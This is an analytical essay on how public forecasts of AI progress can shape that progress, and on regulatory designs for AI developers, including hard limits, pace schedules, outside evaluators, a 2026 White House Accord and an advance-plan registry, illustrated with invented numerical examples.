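The theorem shows that a correct public forecast exists, but not what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would need to know people's whole reaction to the forecast, including how far they will believe it. Suppose that in the investor example, people average the published wait with the ten years they expected before. Publishing a wait of 4 years then leads to an actual wait of 5.5 years, and the correct forecast is 6. A forecaster who misjudges her credibility will therefore get the forecast wrong, even if she understands AI perfectly. Palacio-Vera also cites a 1964 model of farm prices by Rothschild, in which prices never settle if the public forecasts are imperfect.

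The reaction also has to be free of jumps. Suppose a government would halt development if the published wait were under five years, making the actual wait twelve years, and would otherwise do nothing, making it three. Any forecast under five years is then too short and any other forecast is too long, so no forecast can be correct. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think real social reactions have jumps so often that the 1954 result rarely applies. A government could avoid creating a jump by tightening its rules gradually as the published wait gets shorter. Jumps aren't the only obstacle. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

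In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that forecasters don't need the assumption of no jumps if they have many similar cases to learn from and may choose forecasts at random. In the example of the halt, a forecaster could publish slightly under five years in two ninths of cases and exactly five in the rest. Forecasts and actual waits would then both average about five years, yet every forecast would be wrong, by about seven years or by two. Perdomo himself stresses that forecasts can match outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation in those outcomes. This makes the method of little use for an event that happens only once.

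More than one forecast can also be correct. Merton's bank survives if depositors expect it to survive, and fails if they expect it to fail. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". He finds that when nearly everyone is a tracker, a forecaster whom people fully believe can make a correct public forecast even if she could not have made a correct private one. Companies that build data centres because they expect their rivals to build them are trackers. If they dominate, either an early date or a late date could come true, and publishing one helps determine which.

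### Why the best-scoring forecast may not be the honest one

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem into machine learning. For example, a bank that predicts a customer will default can charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes stable forecasts from optimal ones. A stable forecast is the best one for the world it produces, so a forecaster who looks at the results has no reason to change it. An optimal forecast has the smallest average error of all possible forecasts when each is judged in the world it would produce. Policy regret likewise compares plans by how well each would do given the reaction it would cause.

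The two coincide in the examples about waits, where a correct forecast has no error, but they can differ when the outcome depends partly on chance. Suppose forecasters publish the probability that a developer will meet a target date, and the actual probability depends partly on what they publish. Their score is the average squared error, where the outcome counts as 1 if the developer meets the date and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. The table adapts an example from Perdomo and colleagues, with invented numbers.

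| Actual probability, if the published one is $q$ | Published | Actual | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6 + 0.2q$ | 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| $0.6 + 0.2q$ | 83% (optimal) | 77% | 0.183 |
| $0.2 + 0.6q$ | 50% (stable) | 50% | 0.250 |
| $0.2 + 0.6q$ | 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| $0.2 + 0.6q$ | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

In the first two rows, a forecaster does slightly better by exaggerating, because this makes the outcome more certain and therefore easier to predict. When the reaction is stronger, the honest forecast of 50 per cent scores worse than any other, including certainty in either direction, yet repeated updating would still lead to it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes the same problem, in which updating converges on the forecast with the largest error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish learning, or predicting the world as it is, from steering, or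 pushing it towards a state that is easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove when updating converges. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far outcomes can shift when the forecast changes by one unit, $\gamma$ how sharply the error grows as a forecast moves away from the best one, and $\beta$ how quickly the error's slope changes when the data or the forecast change. Updating converges to a single stable forecast if

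$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

and after each round the remaining distance is at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times what it was before. For a single number and squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is that the slope must be less than 1 in size, as in the examples about waits. If any one of the assumptions fails, updating may never settle. They also show that when reactions are weak, the stable forecast and the optimal one are close together.

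The table describes forecasts that pull the outcome towards them, which *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) calls drift. In the paper's other model, reversion, a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems sure to win. Under the reversion formula, if an event would have a 90 per cent chance without any forecast, publishing a forecast of 90 per cent would cut the chance to 64 per cent.

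These results make it harder to score AI forecasters. In the government example, the forecaster who publishes 2 appears to be wrong by six years when the capability arrives in year 8, although her private estimate was right and her warning caused the delay. In the investor example, the forecaster who publishes 4 appears accurate, although her own forecasts caused part of the speed-up. A forecasting platform could reduce the problem by keeping forecasts sealed until after the event, so that nobody can react to them. Public forecasters could instead give a separate forecast for each policy, such as two years without restrictions and eight with them, and reviewers would score the one for the policy that governments adopted. Scoring forecasters on smaller events that their forecasts barely influence would also help, though Sarma and colleagues warn that accuracy on short-term, well-defined questions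 may not carry over to distant, vague ones.

### Evidence that forecasts move AI

The best-documented example is Moore's law. Sarma and colleagues recount how it began as an observation about progress in chips and became a schedule. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, used it as the baseline for its technology roadmap, which helped companies, investors and governments plan together. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" and said companies kept pace with the forecast because they expected to fall behind if they didn't, which makes them trackers in Palacio-Vera's terms. This is good evidence that companies planned around a forecast, but it doesn't show how much more slowly chips would have improved without one.

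Sarma and colleagues say that optimistic AI forecasts attract funding and talent and make regulation seem urgent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or breed complacency. These effects are plausible, but the paper cites no measurements of them. Epoch AI's GATE model produces the same pattern for investment, but that result follows from how the model works, not from observations of investors.

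In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved thirteen years closer, to 2047, within a single year. Forecast timelines have shortened while investment has grown, but this doesn't show that the forecasts attracted the investment, because better models could have caused both. Sarma and colleagues count heavy investment as a fairly robust signal that the industry expects progress soon. If early forecasts also attract investment, a forecaster who cites that spending as independent support for an early date partly counts the forecasts twice. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated.

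*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI might automate AI research within a few years. By late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. The later date could mean that the warning led people to slow AI development, but forecasters also revise dates when progress is slower than they expected. Sarma and colleagues discuss how forecasts shape AI but give no example of a developer or government that changed its plans because of the scenario.

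Forecasts from company leaders are harder to interpret. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that within one to two years AI models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields. He also helps decide how much Anthropic spends on building such models, so his prediction is partly a plan, and it may persuade investors to fund that plan.

Researchers could test for an effect much as Norman and Schlenker did with oil futures and the climate bill, by checking whether chip orders or chipmakers' share prices move in the days after a prominent forecast that contains no new technical results. They could also show an early forecast to a random half of a group of officials and compare the restrictions that each half supports. That would measure what the officials say they would do, which may differ from what they do, but even a rough estimate would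 help show whether the slope is positive or negative.

### Using a forecast in a robust plan

A planner who mistakes a published date for the baseline date can choose a plan that leads to large losses. In the government example, the published forecast of year 6 comes true only because governments respond to it with restrictions. Suppose one government imposes all of them, and it takes year 6 as the date that would hold if it did nothing. In the three-plan example, plan A, which builds defences at ordinary speed, has no loss if the capability arrives in year 6. The government therefore chooses plan A and drops its restrictions. The capability then arrives in year 2, and the loss is 40 units.

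The government needed the private forecast for a world without restrictions. It could ask the forecaster what she had assumed about reactions, or treat the constant and the slope as uncertain and test its plans against many combinations of them. Since experts disagree about whether early warnings mostly attract investors or mostly prompt restrictions, the combinations should include both positive and negative slopes. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Such preparation, like plan B's faster defences, doesn't depend on the forecast coming true.

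Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, combine the two problems in one method. The planner roughly estimates how the world will respond to each decision and prepares for the worst case among the possibilities close to that estimate. After each decision, the planner re-estimates the possibilities that follow from it and decides again. Jia and colleagues prove that under conditions like those of Perdomo and colleagues, the decisions settle at a stable point, and in their simulations they settled faster than with a method that ignored the worst case. But a stable decision may not be the best one, and a government with only one or two attempts can't rely on repetition.

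Regular reviews of an adaptive pathway can also lead to this kind of updating. If officials relax a pace limit whenever published forecasts put dangerous capabilities far off and tighten it whenever they put them close, and forecasters account for each change, the limit and the forecasts may swing back and forth like the forecasts in the government example. Officials can reduce the swings by changing the limit only a little at each review. They can also base triggers on measured capabilities, which a forecast cannot change immediately, although developers may then try to distort the measurements.

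## When the developer writes the plan and creates the hazard

The Environment Agency chose the limit of 50 barrier closures a year, counts the closures, and decides when to change the plan. This works because the Agency gains nothing from a high tide. An AI developer with its own safety policy similarly picks the capability thresholds, runs the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can rewrite the policy. But it also earns money from the models the policy might stop, and it knows more about them than anyone outside the company.

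Gan's race model gives a rough idea of how far self-interest could distort a developer's triggers. In his illustrative calibration, where the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, a racing developer would demand 33 times as large a cut in danger for one more month of delay as developers under a common rule would. If that probability is 25 per cent, the ratio is about seven. A developer that set its trigger for slowing down purely in its own interest would therefore set it far too high for the industry as a whole. Neither ratio includes losses to anyone outside the three companies.

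### Why a firm that sees no disaster keeps going

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2025) models a firm developing a technology that may be safe or dangerous. The firm decides how far to take it and can't undo a step. Going further helps society more if the technology is safe and harms it more if it is dangerous. Given the same evidence, the firm wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, because it bears only part of the harm, keeps an outsized share of the gains, or fears a rival. The firm also learns at least as much as the regulator along the way, and the regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or how soon.

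An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the firm can take the technology to any level from 0 to 12, and it is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If it is safe, society gains as many units as the level. If it is dangerous, society loses half the square of the level, which is 0.5 units at level 1, 8 at level 4 and 72 at level 12. The firm gets the whole gain but bears a quarter of the loss. Society does best if development stops at level 1, but the firm prefers level 4, where society loses 2 units on average. More generally, society's best level equals the odds of safe to dangerous, and the firm's best level is four times as high, up to the maximum of 12.

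Now suppose the firm learns as it goes. Beyond level 4, an accident or an alarming test may reveal that the technology is dangerous, and the firm stops immediately if that happens. If the technology is dangerous, there is a one-in-two chance that the firm finds out by level 8. A firm that gets there without bad news therefore thinks the technology is twice as likely to be safe as dangerous, and at those odds its best level is exactly 8. By level 12, the chance of finding out is two in three, so a firm without bad news puts the odds of safety at three to one, and its best level is 12. At every stage, the lack of bad news makes the firm just confident enough to continue.

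Given the evidence the firm has at level 8, society would have wanted to stop at level 2. The firm stops too late in two thirds of the dangerous cases and does not stop in the other third. Society's expected loss is 14 units, compared with 2 if the firm had learned nothing.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call this pattern weak optimism. They prove that, under a wide class of rules with no hard limit, it is the worst thing for society that a firm could learn. If harm grows faster than benefit as the technology advances, the possible loss has no upper bound.

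Weak optimism is plausible when harm comes in rare, large disasters, because most of the time nothing happens. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. That is good advice for a developer whose interests match society's, but a developer that bears a quarter of the harm can do more damage if it learns a little than if it learns nothing.

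### A free zone and a hard limit

The regulator in the model can tax further development, subsidise it or forbid it, and can base the rule only on what the regulator knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\phi}\;\min_{\mathcal F}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,v(\theta,\ell^*(\phi,\mathcal F))\,\big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the rule, $\mathcal F$ is what the firm learns, and $\ell^*$ is the level at which the firm then chooses to stop. The value to society, $v$, depends on that level and on $\theta$, which indicates whether the technology is safe. Robust decision making tests plans against uncertainty about the world, but the uncertainty here is about what the firm will learn.

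The best rule lets the firm choose any level up to a limit. The limit is the level the regulator would choose if it ran the project without the firm's private knowledge. In the example, the limit is level 1.

The proof has two steps. First, no rule can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by running the project itself, because the firm might turn out to know nothing the regulator doesn't. Second, the free zone with a limit always achieves at least that much. If the firm goes all the way to the limit, it has done what the regulator would have done. If it stops earlier, it has seen something bad enough to deter a firm that cares less about harm than society does, so society would want to stop as well.

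The table shows society's expected gain in units, ignoring tax revenue, under this rule, under no rule, and under a tax of 0.375 units per level. That tax would make a firm that learns nothing stop at level 1. In the middle row, the firm gets just enough good news to keep going under whichever rule it faces.

| What the firm learns | No rule | Tax | Limit at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
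| Just enough good news to keep going | −14 | −4.8 | 0.25 |
| The truth, before it starts | 6 | 6 | 0.5 |

The tax fails because the regulator has to set it for a particular level of confidence, and the firm's confidence grows. The limit has a drawback too, because it stops the firm at level 1 even if the firm knows from the start that the technology is safe, and society then gives up most of the benefit. A planner who judged rules by regret would count that loss, but one who looks only at the worst case does not. Asking the firm how confident it is doesn't help in the worst case, because a weakly optimistic firm would claim to be certain.

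Inside the free zone, the regulator should not reward progress. A firm that earns a subsidy for going further may continue after bad news that would otherwise have stopped it. Koh and Sanguanmoo connect this to financial "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms test new products under relaxed rules. By 2020, more than 50 jurisdictions had some form of sandbox. They cite one estimate that Britain's helped new financial firms raise 15 per cent more capital. They also cite a 2025 legal review by Allen, which argues that regulators began promoting the firms they had admitted and helped harmful products such as predatory loans to spread. A flat entry fee doesn't encourage a firm to continue, because it doesn't depend on how far the firm goes. Koh and Sanguanmoo included one in the 2024 version of their paper.

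The model has only one firm. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest treating several competing firms as a single firm with a greater appetite for risk, which is reasonable if the limit binds them all. But a foreign rival that isn't bound by the limit could keep developing the technology after the others stop.

### Whose evidence moves the limit

The limit should rise or fall with the regulator's confidence that the technology is safe. In the example, if the regulator's own tests move the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, the limit goes from level 1 to level 3. The limit should not change if the firm announces that it now believes the odds are 3:1.

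Company safety policies resemble hard limits, but when those limits apply depends on the company's beliefs. Mengesha surveyed the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found clear internal triggers for stricter safeguards, named decision-makers, and commitments to withhold a model that lacked the required protection. In each case, the company's own staff judged whether a trigger had been met.

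The power to revise the policy makes this worse. In the example, if the firm promised to stop at level 1, then once it gets there it can more than double its expected payoff by rewriting the promise and going on to level 4, even if it has learned nothing new. A regulator has no such incentive to revise its rule. If the firm stops early, that suggests stopping is right, so the regulator has no reason to coax it further. If the firm reaches the limit and asks for more, the regulator still can't tell strong evidence from weak optimism. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, among the rules with the best worst case, the free zone with a limit is the only one the regulator would never want to change partway through.

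Some revisions depend on what rivals do. Mengesha notes that Anthropic left room to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. He says this is the kind of conditional, open rule he wants to see, but that it relaxes a commitment instead of improving anyone's response to a crisis. The clause makes more sense if most of the danger comes from the first developer to cross the threshold, because a second then adds little. In Gan's model, however, each developer adds its own danger, so the second adds as much as the first. If every company had such a clause, one developer crossing without the safeguards could let all the others lower theirs.

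A regulator's beliefs are independent only if the evidence behind them is. Suppose a dangerous model passes a safety test by luck 20 per cent of the time, and a safe one passes 90 per cent of the time. One pass moves the regulator's odds that the model is safe from even to 4.5 to one. But if the developer ran the test three times and handed over one pass, the odds should be only about two to one. A regulator unaware of the other runs would set the limit at 4.5 instead of 2, turning society's expected gain of 0.7 units into a loss of 0.3. These figures are invented, but developers do run many of the tests on their own models, so the regulator needs to know about every run.

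Drug regulation separates the roles, with companies producing the evidence and regulators deciding whether it is enough. Companies test their own drugs, but they may expand testing to larger groups only in phases, and the regulator can halt the process if interim results are poor. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that regulators can also get limits wrong, and that critics think drug regulators have been too strict.

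### Limits that rise with time

Some of a technology's dangers emerge only with time, no matter how widely people use it. In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a firm and a regulator learn both by developing a technology and by waiting. Developing it further risks an irreversible mistake, while waiting delays the benefits.

The best rule is then a schedule of ceilings, one for each period. The regulator works out the best path on its own evidence and lets the firm do as it likes as long as it stays below that path. This rule again has the best worst case, and it is the only such rule the regulator would always want to keep. Waiting has a second benefit if people can use the time to make the technology safer. In the model, a dangerous technology becomes safe at some rate, which falls as the technology advances because larger harms are harder to fix.

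This supports a pace limit without relying on anyone's forecast of the arrival date. The regulator must estimate how likely the technology is to be dangerous and how quickly waiting will reveal whether it is, but doesn't need to know what the developer knows.

The schedule limits how far the firm can go by a given date, but not how fast it moves below that limit. A firm that has fallen behind can catch up in a single jump. In this model the jump itself does no harm, because harm depends only on the level the firm has reached. If much of the danger comes from the steps themselves, and rushed steps are more dangerous, regulators would also need to cap the size of each jump.

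In the same paper, the authors look back at the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments. They think the call now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The absence of harm is evidence of safety, but the same evidence leads the firm in their first model to go too far, so it matters who acts on it. They leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would monitor them.

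### What developers can do that regulators can't

A developer can notice a worrying result the day a test finishes, while a government may learn of it weeks later, if at all. The developer can also stop immediately, without a law or a court order. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three of the 18 months. A government that took three months to confirm a warning and enforce a halt could miss most of that period.

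Koh and Sanguanmoo's result relies on this advantage. Within the free zone, the developer is the planner, and society benefits whenever the developer stops early because of something only it has seen. The hard limit matters only for the decision whether to go further when nothing has gone wrong, which the developer is badly placed to make.

Leaving the whole plan to developers is easiest to defend when they bear most of the harm themselves, when a mistake is reversible, or when the regulator's evidence is so poor that its limit would block a technology that is almost certainly safe. A loss of control over AI would destroy the developer's stake along with everyone else's, so developers have an interest in preventing it. But each developer in Gan's race also expects to gain by arriving first and counts only the danger to itself.

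### Evaluators who see what the company sees

The AI Futures Project's risk cap relies on outside assessors with the same access as employees. The three-rule example shows how such access could help. If an evaluator inside the company saw everything the firm saw, and the regulator could move the limit accordingly, the regulator would let a firm with a technology known to be safe go to level 12. Society's gain in the bottom row would rise from 0.5 to 6, while the gain in each of the other two rows would stay at 0.25. The evaluator would recover most of the benefit lost to the limit without weakening its protection.

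The same evaluator would achieve much less without a limit. If the firm could ignore the findings, it would carry on as before, and the loss in the middle row would still be 14.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for American federal law, would require substantial evidence about models but place few limits on developers. OpenAI argues that democratic governments, not any single company, should decide the pace of AI innovation. The most capable models would need an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced models, before public release. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could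 release the model without penalty.

When evidence is missing, OpenAI's rule lets the developer go ahead, while Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit stays the same until the regulator has evidence for moving it. In the example, a missed deadline would let the firm go to level 4, even though the regulator would have stopped it at level 1. OpenAI defends the deadline by arguing that CAISI is still building its capacity, and that a short-staffed agency with a veto could hold up useful products for reasons unrelated to safety. A government that accepted this argument could instead pay for more evaluators, or allow automatic release only for models below an agreed level of capability.

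A test before public release also comes late for some dangers. A developer has a model's dangerous capabilities as soon as the model exists, and may use it for its own research for months before releasing it. OpenAI has proposed that CAISI-certified assessors periodically assess internal models and how much AI is speeding up AI research, which would partly address this. The company would hire its own auditor for the separate yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety rules. Common standards would limit how lenient that auditor could be, but an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers.

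### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the American president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord calls for four layers of protection at each company. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. An internal team checks that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator examines the company, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find. According to its text, turning the steps into law may make sense over time.

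Gan objects that the accord doesn't limit speed. Each developer still gains as much as before from arriving first, so in his model none of them slows down. If the audits led every developer to double its safety research to 10 per cent of computing power, developers would raise their research share from 50 to 59 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 68 per cent. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 5 per cent. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this, because each company could still choose its pace. A pledge to slow down would also help little unless it bound everyone, since rivals slow only partly when one developer does.

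The objection is right about the text but may understate what the audits could do. In Gan's model, audits can only increase the amount of safety research or make it more productive. But a board committee that read an alarming audit and stopped a training run would slow development directly. Gan says the model doesn't measure how well such oversight works. Whether a committee would stop a run depends on whom its members answer to, and they sit on the board of a company that loses money when it stops. The outside auditor is the only one of the four layers outside the company, and the accord gives it no power to halt anything.

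The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings could lead to a common rule, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. The law firm Crowell & Moring has already raised this concern. Under American guidance, joint work on standards is judged case by case. Gan suggests treating agreements about safety and the pace of research separately from agreements about prices or output, though he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Leading companies could use a pause to protect their position, so a government would have reason to approve the terms and attend the meetings.

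### Plans that companies file in advance

Mengesha, who proposed the Scenario Response Registry, gives three reasons why companies don't write crisis plans on their own. A precise trigger takes away the room that a vague policy leaves a company to bargain with regulators and react to competitors. A trigger that fires by mistake damages the company's credibility and creates pressure to relax the rules. Keeping signposts up to date costs money every year, while most of the benefit goes to others.

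Other fields have overcome some of these obstacles. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report serious outbreaks within a fixed time. Nuclear operators use a shared scale for classifying accidents, so they don't have to argue over definitions during an emergency. Mengesha points out that these systems grew out of decades of experience, including disasters, and that AI companies and governments may not have that long.

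Each filing would be dated and follow a standard format. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios and the criteria for judging plans, so that no company could set the test for its own plan. The detailed plans could stay confidential, available only to the public authority and the parties that need to coordinate. The authority could then see when two companies were each relying on the other to act first, which neither company could tell from its own plan.

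Gan's illustrative formulas give a rough idea of how large the registry's bonds would have to be for companies to act on their declared triggers. Suppose a developer has promised to pause research for twelve months if a certain test result appears, and it appears at the start of the 18-month stretch. If its rivals continue at full speed and it resumes at full speed after the pause, it finishes about five months behind them. Its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to 25 per cent and its expected payoff by about 13 per cent, not counting the danger that the pause removes. A developer that saw little danger would forfeit a bond worth less than that loss rather than pause.

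Raising the bond a company loses by ignoring its trigger also gives it more reason to declare a trigger that will never fire, because the company writes the trigger itself. The registry's rewards for better plans give companies a reason to be specific. But one of those rewards, access to public computing power, also subsidizes further development, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's result counts against subsidies. It would be safer for the panel to set the thresholds and for companies to file only what they would do on reaching them.
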